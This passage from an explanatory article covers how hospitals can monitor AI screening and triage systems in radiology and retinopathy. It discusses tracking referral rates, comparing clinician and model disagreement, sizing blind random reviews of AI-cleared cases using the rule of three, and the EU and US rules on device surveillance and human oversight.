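Radiologists would probably be less affected, since they know that most X-rays don't show a collapsed lung. The X-ray queue may also have been less lopsided than the one in the experiment. If 3% of the test patients had a collapsed lung too, between 12% and 16% of the referred patients would have had one. But a clinician who expected half of the referred cases to be abnormal might still raise too many false alarms. Telling clinicians roughly what mix to expect would take almost no effort, though the study did not test it.

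### Counting referrals

The easiest check is to count how many cases the system refers, clears and calls positive each week. This can detect a change quickly because it doesn't require waiting for diagnoses. In the Scottish study, researchers noticed that the recall rate had jumped on different dates for different machines, and they found the software upgrade in the information stored with the images. A single rate for the whole programme would have shown only a gradual rise.

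Counting referrals alone is not enough to catch a failing threshold. If a new scanner lowers every score, as the Philips machine seems to have done, the system may refer fewer cases and clear more, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

Referral rates for small groups need to be measured over longer periods. If a clinic sees 1,000 patients a week and the system normally refers 20%, chance alone will rarely take the weekly rate outside 16% to 24%. For a group that makes up 5% of patients, the range is about 3% to 37%, so a weekly check would miss all but the most extreme changes. Over three months, the range narrows to about 15% to 25%. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that chance alone will always produce some gap between the best and worst groups, and that comparisons should stay within one hospital, because a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between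 races.

Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve, which is another reason to break the figures down by patient group. They recommend documenting what happens to the cases a model declines.

### Disagreement on referred cases

The system still computes a prediction for each referred case, so a hospital can compare it with the clinician's diagnosis. Clinicians should record their diagnosis before seeing the prediction, or automation bias will make the two agree too often. If disagreement rises from 30% to 45%, something has probably changed, though it could be the clinicians' accuracy rather than the model's.

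A steady rate of disagreement between clinicians and the model on referred cases is only weakly reassuring. The model refers the cases it is unsure about, but its worst failures are confident errors, which it does not refer. On the Philips mammograms, many of the missed cancers might never have been referred.

Updates to the AI itself are easier to check. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes comparing versions on a fixed set of test mammograms before relying on the new version. But a fixed set can't reveal a problem with a new scanner, because all its images came from earlier scanners.

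### Reviewing the cases nobody saw

Finding confident errors requires someone to review cases the AI did not refer. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked every image as a safety measure. That is sensible in a trial but saves clinicians no work, so in routine use a hospital would review a random sample.

The sample should include cases from the whole range of scores. Reviewing only those near the threshold would miss the most confident errors. The review should also be blind, with retained cases mixed into the ordinary queue, because clinicians who know that the AI has cleared a case may look less carefully.

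To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the patients it clears, a hospital has to review 2,995 cleared patients and find no misses. This figure comes from the calculation behind the rule of three. If the miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no misses among 2,995 patients would be 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, or just under 5%. If the review finds any misses, the hospital has to review more patients.

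| Misses found | Cleared patients to review |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |

The hospital should choose the sample size in advance. If it extends the sample each time it finds a miss, it gets extra chances to pass, and its confidence falls below 95%.

A safe system can fail the smallest audit by chance. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists found about 1 cancer per 7,700 examinations tagged normal. At that rate, about a third of samples of 2,995 examinations would contain at least one cancer.

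The reviewers will also miss some cases. If they spot only 70% of the AI's misses, the hospital needs about 4,280 reviews with no misses found. They might spot even fewer, since a cancer that looks normal to the AI may look normal to a radiologist too. Linking the records to a cancer registry would catch some of the rest, but only after months or years.

Reading 2,995 mammograms at PRAIM's average of 39 seconds per normal-tagged examination would take about 32 hours, which is little work for a programme that clears tens of thousands of women a year. However, the result applies only to the programme as a whole. A separate guarantee for each of ten machines would take ten times as many reviews.

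One miss per 1,000 cleared patients is also a loose limit for screening. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer and the system clears 60% of all women screened, it could miss a tenth of the cancers and still meet the limit. Lowering the limit to 1 in 5,000 would require almost 15,000 reviews.

Random review is slow to detect a sudden failure. A hospital that spreads 2,995 reviews over a year does about 58 a week. If a scanner upgrade raised the miss rate to 1 in 200 cleared patients, the hospital would need about ten weeks of reviews to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. After a known change to a scanner, it would be safer for clinicians to read every case from that machine until the hospital has checked the threshold.

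### What the rules require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how their devices perform in use and to report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, people must also be able to oversee a high-risk system and override its output, and must be made aware of the risk of automation bias. The AI Act's duties will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest.

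In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. No general federal rule requires a clinician to check every AI result. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images.

Incident reports are a poor way to find wrongly cleared patients. A cancer that the AI missed looks like any other cancer diagnosed between screenings, unless someone goes back to the original images and checks who, if anyone, read them.
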